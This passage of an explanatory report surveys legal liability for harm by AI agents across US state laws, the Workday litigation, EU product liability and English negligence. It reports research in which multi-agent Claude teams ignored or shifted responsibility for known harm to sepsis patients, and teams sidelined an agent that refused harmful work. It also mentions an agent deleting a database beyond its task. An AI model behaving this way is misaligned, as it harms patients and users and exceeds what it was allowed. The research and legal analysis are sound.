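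The exception would not help with blame that leaks to the victim, because the victim's share is deducted from the award first. Blame leaked only to the victim in 23 of the 97 judgments. The exception could also hurt users. If the deployer is a failed start-up and the user is a small firm with insurance, the firm might have to pay both shares. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a cost to smaller AI companies but expect the incentive to prevent harm to outweigh it. Their experiment measured neither effect.

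A clearer instruction to jurors might address leakage more directly. The participants heard that the AI could not bear fault, but not who answers for what it does. Where the law makes the deployer answerable, a judge could tell jurors to treat the AI's conduct as the deployer's. Researchers could test that instruction with the same cases.

The percentages can't be taken as forecasts of real verdicts. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then argue with one another. The cases also treated developer and deployer as one company, so the results don't show how people would divide fault between the two.

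### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, blame that moves to a user may fall on someone who had limited control over the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system, at the expense of its nearest human operator.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators relied on misleading readings, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had not given them the reading they needed, and the plant's managers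 had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the failure began.

A person in a crumple zone may still deserve some blame, and not everyone who supervises a machine is in one. McGee, the Tesla driver, fits the description only partly, because he had a clear view of the road and could have braked. The operators at Three Mile Island fit it better, because the gauge they needed did not exist.

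Some office workers are in a similar position. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used decision software, including five in banking whose systems approved or refused loans. One said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another had seen the system approve a loan for one of two friends in very similar situations and refuse the other, and he could only tell the customer that he didn't know why. Bank staff also thought that bankruptcies following a medical emergency or a natural disaster deserved a second look, but the system gave them few ways to add that information.

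The doctors in the study were better off, because they made the final decision and could ignore the software. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the bank workers' problem of having to answer for decisions they no longer made. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and loan-approval software is not necessarily an agent. But *‘Let Me Explain’*, by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, found experts in banking, biotechnology and recruitment who also had to present AI decisions to clients and could not overturn them.

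A common response is to name a person who answers for the AI. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group recommended in September 2026 that companies name a human accountable for every decision. This is useful if the person can see the reasons for a decision and has the time and authority to stop it, but otherwise it only settles in advance whom to blame.

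People can also shift responsibility in the other direction, from themselves to the AI. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which managers checked documents with deliberate errors. The researchers attributed the same documents to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference. But 23% of the 1,261 managers surveyed worked at organisations that list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. Within that group, those who believed an AI employee had written the documents caught 16% fewer errors than those who believed an AI tool had. They also assigned about nine percentage points less responsibility to themselves and eight more to the AI.

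Krass concludes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article on an MIT website, that treating agents as employees creates as many problems as it solves. This conclusion is too strong for a preliminary draft whose main result comes from a subgroup of at most about 290 people, divided among three labels. But the result suggests that a company that calls its agent a colleague should check whether staff still review the agent's work.

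### Agents that left the checking to others

People in a group sometimes do less to prevent harm because each expects someone else to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents behave similarly.

They built on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. On average, the teams achieved better business results but followed ethical guidelines less closely. In some of the consulting exercises, one agent refused to work on a harmful proposal, so the others stopped emailing that agent and finished the proposal without it.

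In Srinivasan and colleagues' first task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. The agents had to choose how many patients to miss to save money.

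The other programming task was to write software that recommends 50 news articles. It posed a similar conflict, because the most-viewed articles were mostly misinformation.

One agent did each task alone, and a team of nine did it together. The team's project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders could not message one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

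| Model | Sepsis cases caught: team's shortfall | Misinformation recommended: team's excess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |

For Mythos Preview, a shortfall of 59 percentage points means the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did. But the same model had the smallest gap on the news task. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

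To look for diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but did nothing, argued that it needed no fixing, or wrote that fixing it was another agent's job.

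On the sepsis task, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, averaged over the five models. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, so those behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. This may be partly because teams rarely noticed the misinformation at all. The 84% does not prove causation, because the researchers observed whether agents ran these checks but did not assign some teams to run them.

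### Which remedies worked

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. One change was to appoint a safety lead, a coder who had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal and could edit any file to do so. Another was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

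| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination of a safety lead and a document was the most reliable, although it closed only about two-thirds of the gap on the news task. The lead alone worked well on the sepsis task but made almost no difference on the news task. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. It did not make them test the whole program more often.

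Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw.

The researchers also tested their remedies on ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious, such as a request for help evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, a team with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. For most other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller to begin with.

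### What to tell an agent about responsibility

The researchers told all eight coders that they were responsible, but this did not reliably help. A safety lead, by contrast, had a specific job and permission to do it. For a deployer, "Run the finished program on real patient records, and fix or report any missed cases before release" is probably a better instruction than "You are responsible for safety".

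Nobody told the agents that they were not responsible, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about the effect of that message. Nobody mentioned compensation to them either. A company can tell customers that it accepts no liability without telling its agent anything, so a liability disclaimer need not make the agent careless. An instruction such as "Safety is not your concern, because the user will check" is more worrying, because it would encourage the agent to leave problems to somebody else. Nobody has yet tested whether it would have that effect on a single agent.

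An agent's statements about responsibility are a poor guide to its behavior. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans* (2026) studied agents making risky decisions with a partner and found that the agents' judgments of who was responsible had little connection with how far they compromised. As with the PocketOS confession, a deployer should rely on the logs instead.

Broader authority also carries risks. The PocketOS agent deleted a database because it went beyond its task. Many of the coders in these teams let harm through because they kept to their assigned tasks, but Srinivasan and colleagues recognise that this is often the safe thing to do. A deployer could limit the risk by, for example, letting a safety lead edit any file in a test copy while requiring a person's approval before anything reaches patients.

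The results come only from Claude models, and the two programming tasks had goals that no agent could meet at the same time. A team with achievable goals might do better. Even so, the deployer decides how to divide the work and whether anyone checks the finished product. If a deployer splits a dangerous job among nine agents and assigns none of them to test the result, a victim has a good argument that the deployer was negligent, however carefully each agent did its part.

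## California and Colorado: statutes on denying or passing on responsibility

California has banned companies from defending themselves in civil lawsuits over an AI agent by blaming the AI. Colorado has banned the same defence in cases about automated decisions on people's jobs, loans and housing, and has also restricted contracts that shift liability for discrimination to somebody else. Neither state has a general rule about who pays when an agent causes harm.

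### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule covers developers, deployers and users. The definition of AI is broad enough to include a chatbot, a payment agent or a car's automatic steering.

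Defendants keep their other defences. They can argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault.

In the invoice case, neither the bookkeeping service nor the property manager could argue in a California court that the agent chose the wrong roofing company by itself. But the service could still blame the manager's hasty instruction, the manager could blame the service's missing check, and both could blame the developer for a model that confuses similar names. AB 316 would allow a jury to put 50% of the fault on the service and 40% on the manager, or the reverse.

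Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, argued that AI had already coaxed children into self-harm and that someone should be held responsible. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she called the bill "a simple but powerful guardrail". Companies had reason to worry that judges would read the ban too broadly and exclude evidence that a harm was unforeseeable. According to a California Legislature analysis, the legislature addressed this by amending the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

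One could also object that AB 316 does too little. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and Air Canada lost its case even though no such statute applied. A company that can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own can still make much the same point by arguing that no careful company would have expected an agent to do this, and courts will have to distinguish the two defences.

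The ban is still useful because it stops a defendant's lawyer from inviting jurors to assign part of the fault to the software. But it does not specify who should bear that part instead, so blame could still shift to users and victims, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

AB 316 does not affect terms of service either. If a contract limits a supplier's liability to $120, the supplier can give up the argument about autonomy and still rely on the limit. Other California law voids terms that excuse a company's own fraud or wilful injury, but fraud and wilful injury are hard to prove after an ordinary software failure.

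### Which decisions Colorado's law covers

The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. That act would have required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by their AI systems, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The new law mostly requires notices and explanations. It also has rules on dividing liability, which the 2024 act lacked, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

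The law covers software that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services. Ranking or scoring people counts as influence if it affects the outcome. The law therefore covers an agent that screens tenants but would not cover the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Its liability rules apply only to claims of unlawful discrimination.

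A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits them. The policy is a kind of disclaimer that has some legal effect here, but it isn't enough by itself. A landlord who sets up a chatbot to rank tenants cannot rely on the developer's policy to escape the law.

Colorado has its own version of AB 316, under which using automated technology in a consequential decision does not excuse a company from any duty or liability under state or federal law. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

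### A 60/40 split with an insolvent employer

In a discrimination case under the Colorado law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their relative shares. It cannot assign a share to the victim unless existing law already allows that, which should keep some responsibility from shifting to victims.

Suppose an employer uses a developer's screening tool as intended, and the tool unlawfully rejects an older applicant, who loses $100,000 in wages. The court finds the employer 60% at fault for ignoring signs of bias and the developer 40% at fault for testing the model poorly. The law creates no new joint and several liability, so if the employer is insolvent, the applicant normally collects only $40,000, the developer's share.

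| Situation | Employer pays | Developer pays | Applicant bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Employer insolvent | $0 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Employer insolvent, if joint and several liability applied | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Employer insolvent and solely liable because it used the tool in a way the developer never intended or offered | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

The case for several liability is that a developer cannot control its customers' finances and should not have to insure them. But the developer at least chose to sell to this employer and could have asked about its finances, while the applicant probably did not know the tool existed.

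The last row covers the developer's protection against customers who misuse its product. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Any one of these is enough, so a developer that writes "not for hiring decisions" in its manual but advertises faster hiring is not protected. Tesla's warnings and advertising conflicted in a similar way, and under Colorado's wording the advertising would count despite the warnings.

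From January, developers must also warn deployers about known risks, limitations and harmful uses.

### Void indemnities

Developers often try to shift liability to their customers by contract. Suppose the tool's contract had required the employer to cover all discrimination claims. If both companies were solvent, the developer could pay the applicant $40,000 and then recover it from the employer. The employer would then bear the whole $100,000 loss, though it was only 60% at fault. Colorado makes such a promise void to the extent that it protects a party from liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. The same rule prevents a large employer from making a small developer cover the employer's share.

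An exception covers a developer whose customer used the system for decisions it was not meant to make, if the developer had given the customer the required documentation. Both sides may still buy insurance.

Under the insurance exception, a company can still pay someone else to take the risk. This answers much of the objection a business could raise, that two well-advised companies should be free to assign the risk to whichever can bear it more cheaply. An insurer charges for taking the risk and may ask how the tool was tested, whereas a small employer that accepts a standard contract often takes on the risk without pricing it. The developer may raise its prices to cover the liability it keeps, but the price of the tool will then at least reflect its risk.

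### What applicants can demand, and who can sue

Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must explain in plain language what part the system played. The applicant may ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, access to the main evidence and enough information to understand the output, and may not simply defer to the system. The bank workers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed would not qualify, because they had to explain loan decisions they could not change. But an employer with thousands of applicants could refuse reviews on the ground that they are not commercially reasonable.

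Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue. A rejected applicant can still bring any claim that existing law allows, and complying with the new law is not a defence to such a claim.

### Mobley v. Workday

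Under Colorado's law, applicants won't need to prove that a software company was acting for the employer. Derek Mobley does have to prove this in his federal case against Workday, which sells hiring software. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's systems and that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He sued Workday rather than the employers who rejected him.

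Federal discrimination laws treat an employer's agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, as an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case against Workday continue on this theory in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). A company can be liable if employers delegate traditional hiring functions to it, as Labor and Employment Law Insights explains in *California court finds that HR vendors using artificial intelligence can be liable* (2024). The law firm Seyfarth quotes the judge's distinction between Workday and the maker of a spreadsheet. Workday's tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others, whereas employers delegate no responsibility to a spreadsheet. On this reasoning, a vendor that automates more of a decision will find it harder to call its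 product a mere tool.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed Mobley to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined. In 2026, she let claims under California law go forward because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group and refuse class treatment for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", because each employer switches on and configures the features and decides whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that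 had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison counts against the plaintiffs, but it does not rule out discrimination. Most applicants for most jobs hear nothing or get a rejection, so two groups of employers could have similar overall results even if one rejected older people more often. Workday also says the records contain no data on age, which makes age discrimination hard to test for.

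Workday also has an argument unrelated to AI. According to HR Dive, it argued in January 2026 that federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from neutral practices that happen to disadvantage older people. Two federal appeals courts have agreed, although neither binds a court in California. If this argument succeeds, the age claim could fail even if Workday was the employers' agent.

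Lin will hear the November motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members will have to sue individually, and few are likely to over a single lost job. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### New York's bills on chatbot notices

Two New York bills, neither of which has become law, deal with disclaimers more directly than AB 316. Under both, a company could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot.

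As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025) would have made companies liable if their chatbots gave advice or took actions reserved for licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers. Injured people could have sued for damages. The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that it is already a crime for a person to pretend to be a doctor and that chatbots should meet the same standard. The New York State Bar Association's Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026).

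The strongest criticism came from business. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) argues that an operator could be liable for health information even if its chatbot stated clearly that it was not a doctor and claimed no credentials. The council called this "strict liability for honest conduct". It asked for protection for chatbots that identify themselves as AI, claim no licence and refer users to a professional.

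The council had a good point about the original text. The sponsors narrowed the bill in May 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025) would now prohibit only knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. It also exempts operators whose users deliberately get around the safeguards. A chatbot that answers a health question without claiming to be a professional would no longer break the rule, so the ban on disclaimers is easier to defend. If a chatbot introduces itself as a doctor, a notice elsewhere on the page that it is an AI should not excuse the operator.

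The operator would still have to display that line. The bill therefore makes the notice compulsory without letting it limit liability.

But the sponsors also removed injured people's right to sue. Gonzalez had written in March that people "should have the right to seek damages", but only the attorney general could enforce the amended bill, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The penalties would go to the state, so a patient who followed a fake doctor's advice would need another legal claim to recover anything. Both versions exempt developers that only license their technology to an operator. The bill went back to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the legislative session ends this year.

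The other bill, New York's *Senate Bill 5668* (2025), reads almost like a response to the Air Canada case. A company that uses a chatbot instead of human staff could not disclaim liability for misleading information that costs a user money, and would have to keep the chatbot's answers consistent with the company's official policies. The company would escape liability if it corrected the information and substantially repaired the harm within 30 days of learning of it. Air Canada could have done that by paying Moffatt the fare difference in the first month. If the information led to bodily harm, the company could not disclaim liability at all.

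These rules apply to false or harmful information, so they might not help the user whose agent bought the $1,900 ticket without telling her anything untrue. The bill has been in committee since January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S05668*.

### Could the federal government override these rules?

Congress could replace state liability rules with national ones but has shown little sign of doing so. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported in October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned the states not to regulate it either. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal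 a state statute, so the task force must persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

Two Senate bills from 2025, neither of which appears to have passed, would change liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, let victims sue developers over defective designs and stop companies from using contracts to waive that liability. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many claims over errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI, if the developers publish specified information about the model. The professional would remain responsible to the client.

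Supporters of a national rule argue that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of requirements. This argument is more persuasive for Colorado's notice and record-keeping requirements, which companies have to build into their products, than for rules on who pays after a harm. Companies already sell cars and medicines in states that divide fault differently. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding a liability rule, developers would have fewer rules to follow, but people like the rejected applicant could lose protection.

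A federal ban on state AI regulation would probably block Colorado's notice requirements. Whether it also blocked AB 316 would depend on its wording, because California could argue that people are ordinarily responsible for the tools they use and that AB 316 only applies this rule to AI.

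## European Union and English law on harm caused by AI

Under new European Union rules, the maker of a defective AI agent has to compensate people the agent injures even if the maker was careful, and no contract term can change that. In England, a person injured by the same agent usually has to prove that somebody was negligent. A firm whose only loss is financial cannot claim under the EU rules, and in both systems any claim it has depends mostly on its contract.

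### When software is a defective product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It can also cover an older agent if an update or the agent's own learning changes it substantially, because the law then treats the agent as a new product.

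The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive says it is, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Information is still not a product, so the new directive does not cover bad medical advice in an e-book. A chatbot that gives the same advice is harder to classify, because the advice is information but the system that produced it is software. Vos (2026), who heads the civil courts of England and Wales, expects "legal difficulty and even confusion" over which digital services count as products in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*.

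A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The court considers how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration while operating a machine, so a carmaker in Tesla's position could not argue that a driver's inattention was unforeseeable.

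According to the preamble, a warning alone does not make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This goes further than California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, because under EU law the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care.

But a preamble only guides judges in reading the articles, and one article gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might raise this defence after a strange failure, but would probably struggle to prove it, because the test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone and the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product. For an agent that its developer keeps updating, that could include much of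 what researchers have learned since the launch. Member states may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

### Whom a victim can sue, and what she must prove

An injured person can sue the manufacturer of the agent and the manufacturer of any defective component, such as the model inside it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. Distributors are liable only if they fail to identify one of these companies, or their own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

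A deployer is not liable under the directive just for using an agent, but it counts as a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use, put its own name on someone else's agent, or substantially modified an agent before putting it into service. A clinic that licenses a prescription agent and presents it to patients under the clinic's brand may therefore take on the manufacturer's liability.

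Parties liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, so if the agent's maker and the model's developer are both liable and the maker is bankrupt, the developer pays the whole award. The award is not reduced because an outsider contributed to the harm, for example by hacking the agent through a security flaw, but it can be reduced if the victim was also at fault.

Contracts cannot limit this liability at the victim's expense, and member states may not cap it by law. Doctronic's old one-dollar limit would have had no effect on a European patient's claim under the directive. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves afterwards. A manufacturer that uses a small firm's software as a component may agree not to recover the money from that firm.

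The victim still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. With an AI agent, most of the evidence is on the company's servers, so the directive makes proof easier. Once the victim has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form she can understand. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A missing log can be enough for this presumption if the law required the product to keep one.

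If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the victim would have to explain how a model works internally, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption. "Likely" isn't defined as a specific probability, and national courts may well interpret it in different ways.

### The harms that the directive leaves out

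Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction of data that is not used professionally. A freelance photographer could claim for a laptop that she uses for both work and family, but not for her clients' pictures on it.

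Pure financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim under the directive. It would therefore not have helped PocketOS, which lost business data, or Jake Moffatt, who paid too much for a ticket. It also would not help a rejected job applicant or the traveller whose agent bought a $1,900 flight. It would cover a crash like the one on Card Sound Road, or a bleed caused by a wrong prescription.

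One argument for these limits is that they avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, which is why the EU's legislators excluded professional data. Another is that the maker of a payment agent cannot easily predict how much money its customers will put through it. But agents that pay bills, write code and screen applicants mostly cause the kinds of loss that the directive excludes.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of these cases. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. Firms as well as individuals could have used the directive. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

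National law therefore still governs claims for financial loss, and it varies widely between countries. French law generally allows claims for money lost through carelessness, while German law mostly limits them to contracts and particular kinds of wrong. Two firms that lose the same sum because of the same AI agent could therefore get different results in France and Germany.

### What the UK taskforce concluded

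The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which Vos chairs, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. Judges don't have to follow it, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and negligence law to govern most of the rest.

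**Vicarious liability.** An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's careless use of AI, but not for the AI system itself. The final statement also covers "non-delegable" duties, which an organisation cannot hand over to a supplier. A hospital owes its patients such a duty. It can therefore be liable for a faulty AI tool even if it chose and supervised the tool with care, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. Non-delegable duties have much the same effect as vicarious liability, but they arise in only a few relationships.

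**Negligence.** A duty of care becomes less likely further up the supply chain. The taskforce's example is a radiologist who uses AI to read scans. The radiologist owes the patient a duty whether or not they use AI. The developer of the scanning tool may owe one if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The developer of the general-purpose model on which the tool is built probably owes none for uses it could not foresee. As Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains, the carelessness often lies in people's decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in the output itself.

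The taskforce thinks a developer that sends out updates to fix risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care, which could discourage developers from fixing risks. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *AI liability*, recognises this perverse incentive but expects it to be outweighed, because withholding a fix makes both an accident and a finding of carelessness more likely.

**Causation.** A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. This is difficult if nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did. The taskforce suggests simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. Suppose experts rerun a payment task 100 times without a check on new accounts and 100 times with it. The agent pays the wrong company 40 times without the check and twice with it. If the check never causes errors, it would have prevented 38 of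 the 40 wrong payments, or 95%. A court could reasonably conclude that the missing check caused the wrong payment in the actual case. The experts would need the same version of the model, which the supplier may have retired.

If a company failed to keep records, the court can draw inferences against it. Where several parties' carelessness contributed to a single harm, the claimant may only need to show that one party's contribution was material. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court, relaxed the requirement further for workers who had developed cancer from asbestos. Scientists could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer, so it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have not extended that exception beyond personal injury.

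**Failing to use AI.** A professional could be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have, for example if a radiologist misses a cancer that an available system would have detected. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the *Bolam* test still applies. Under that test, doctors are generally not negligent if they act as a responsible body of doctors would. As long as many good radiologists work without AI, a patient will find it hard to show that theirs should have used it.

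### When a disclaimer prevents a duty from arising

In England, a disclaimer can sometimes defeat a claim before a court considers whether the speaker was careless. The leading case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay its bills. According to *Hedley Byrne Heller*, a case summary from Sapienza University of Rome, Easipower's bank replied for free, under the heading "without responsibility on the part of this bank", that the company was "considered good for its ordinary business engagements". Easipower went into liquidation and the agency lost £17,000.

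The House of Lords held that a person who carelessly gives information can be liable for purely financial loss, even without a contract, if they took responsibility for the information and the other person reasonably relied on it. But the bank had expressly refused that responsibility, so it owed no duty and the agency lost its case.

Parliament has since limited this defence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. It can exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if it proves that the exclusion is reasonable. A person who knew about or agreed to an exclusion has not necessarily accepted the risk. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now applies similar controls to consumer contracts.

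In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords held that a notice disclaiming responsibility must be reasonable, even if a company argues that the notice prevented any duty from arising. A surveyor had valued a house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, and the chimney later collapsed. The judges found the notice unreasonable after considering the buyer's weak bargaining position, the cost of a second survey, the difficulty of the work and which side could more easily insure.

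These factors suggest that an AI company could more easily defend a notice that nobody has reviewed its chatbot's answers if the chatbot is free than if it is a paid service advertised as an expert. A&O Shearman report the taskforce's view that a provider is less likely to answer for a statement as its own if it clearly labels the text as AI-generated and says nobody has reviewed it. The Munich court was stricter with Google, but the overviews in that case carried no such notice. Wong argues in *Chatbots duty of care* that a general disclaimer should not remove an AI adviser's duty entirely, since it would be odd to allow that for a human who gives detailed medical advice for a fee.

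Disclaimers can matter for payments as well as statements. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that negligence claims for economic loss require a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility. A company that has disclaimed responsibility will argue that no such relationship existed. A patient with a physical injury does not normally need to prove one.

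### A patient who gets the wrong dose

Suppose a hospital's agent renews a blood thinner at an old, higher dose. The patient has a serious bleed and loses €60,000 in earnings and care costs.

In the EU, she can sue the company that made the agent. An agent that ignores a newer prescription in the records is probably less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If she can't tell what went wrong, she can ask for the logs. The company cannot rely on its terms or on a general warning that AI makes mistakes. It owes her the same amount even if the hospital also failed to check the renewal. Whether the hospital is also liable depends on national law.

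In England, the patient's best claim is against the hospital. The taskforce thinks an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, could have to pay for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps. The trust would then seek a contribution from the developer, as *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes. The same reasoning should apply to a prescription agent, so the patient wouldn't have to work out which company in the chain made the mistake.

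If she had used an app at home, with no hospital involved, the two systems would differ much more. The EU rules would still apply to the app's developer. The English statute on defective products, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, so she would usually have to prove that the developer was negligent. If she had paid for the app, she might also argue that it was not of satisfactory quality, a claim that does not require proof of negligence.

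### A firm that loses £100,000

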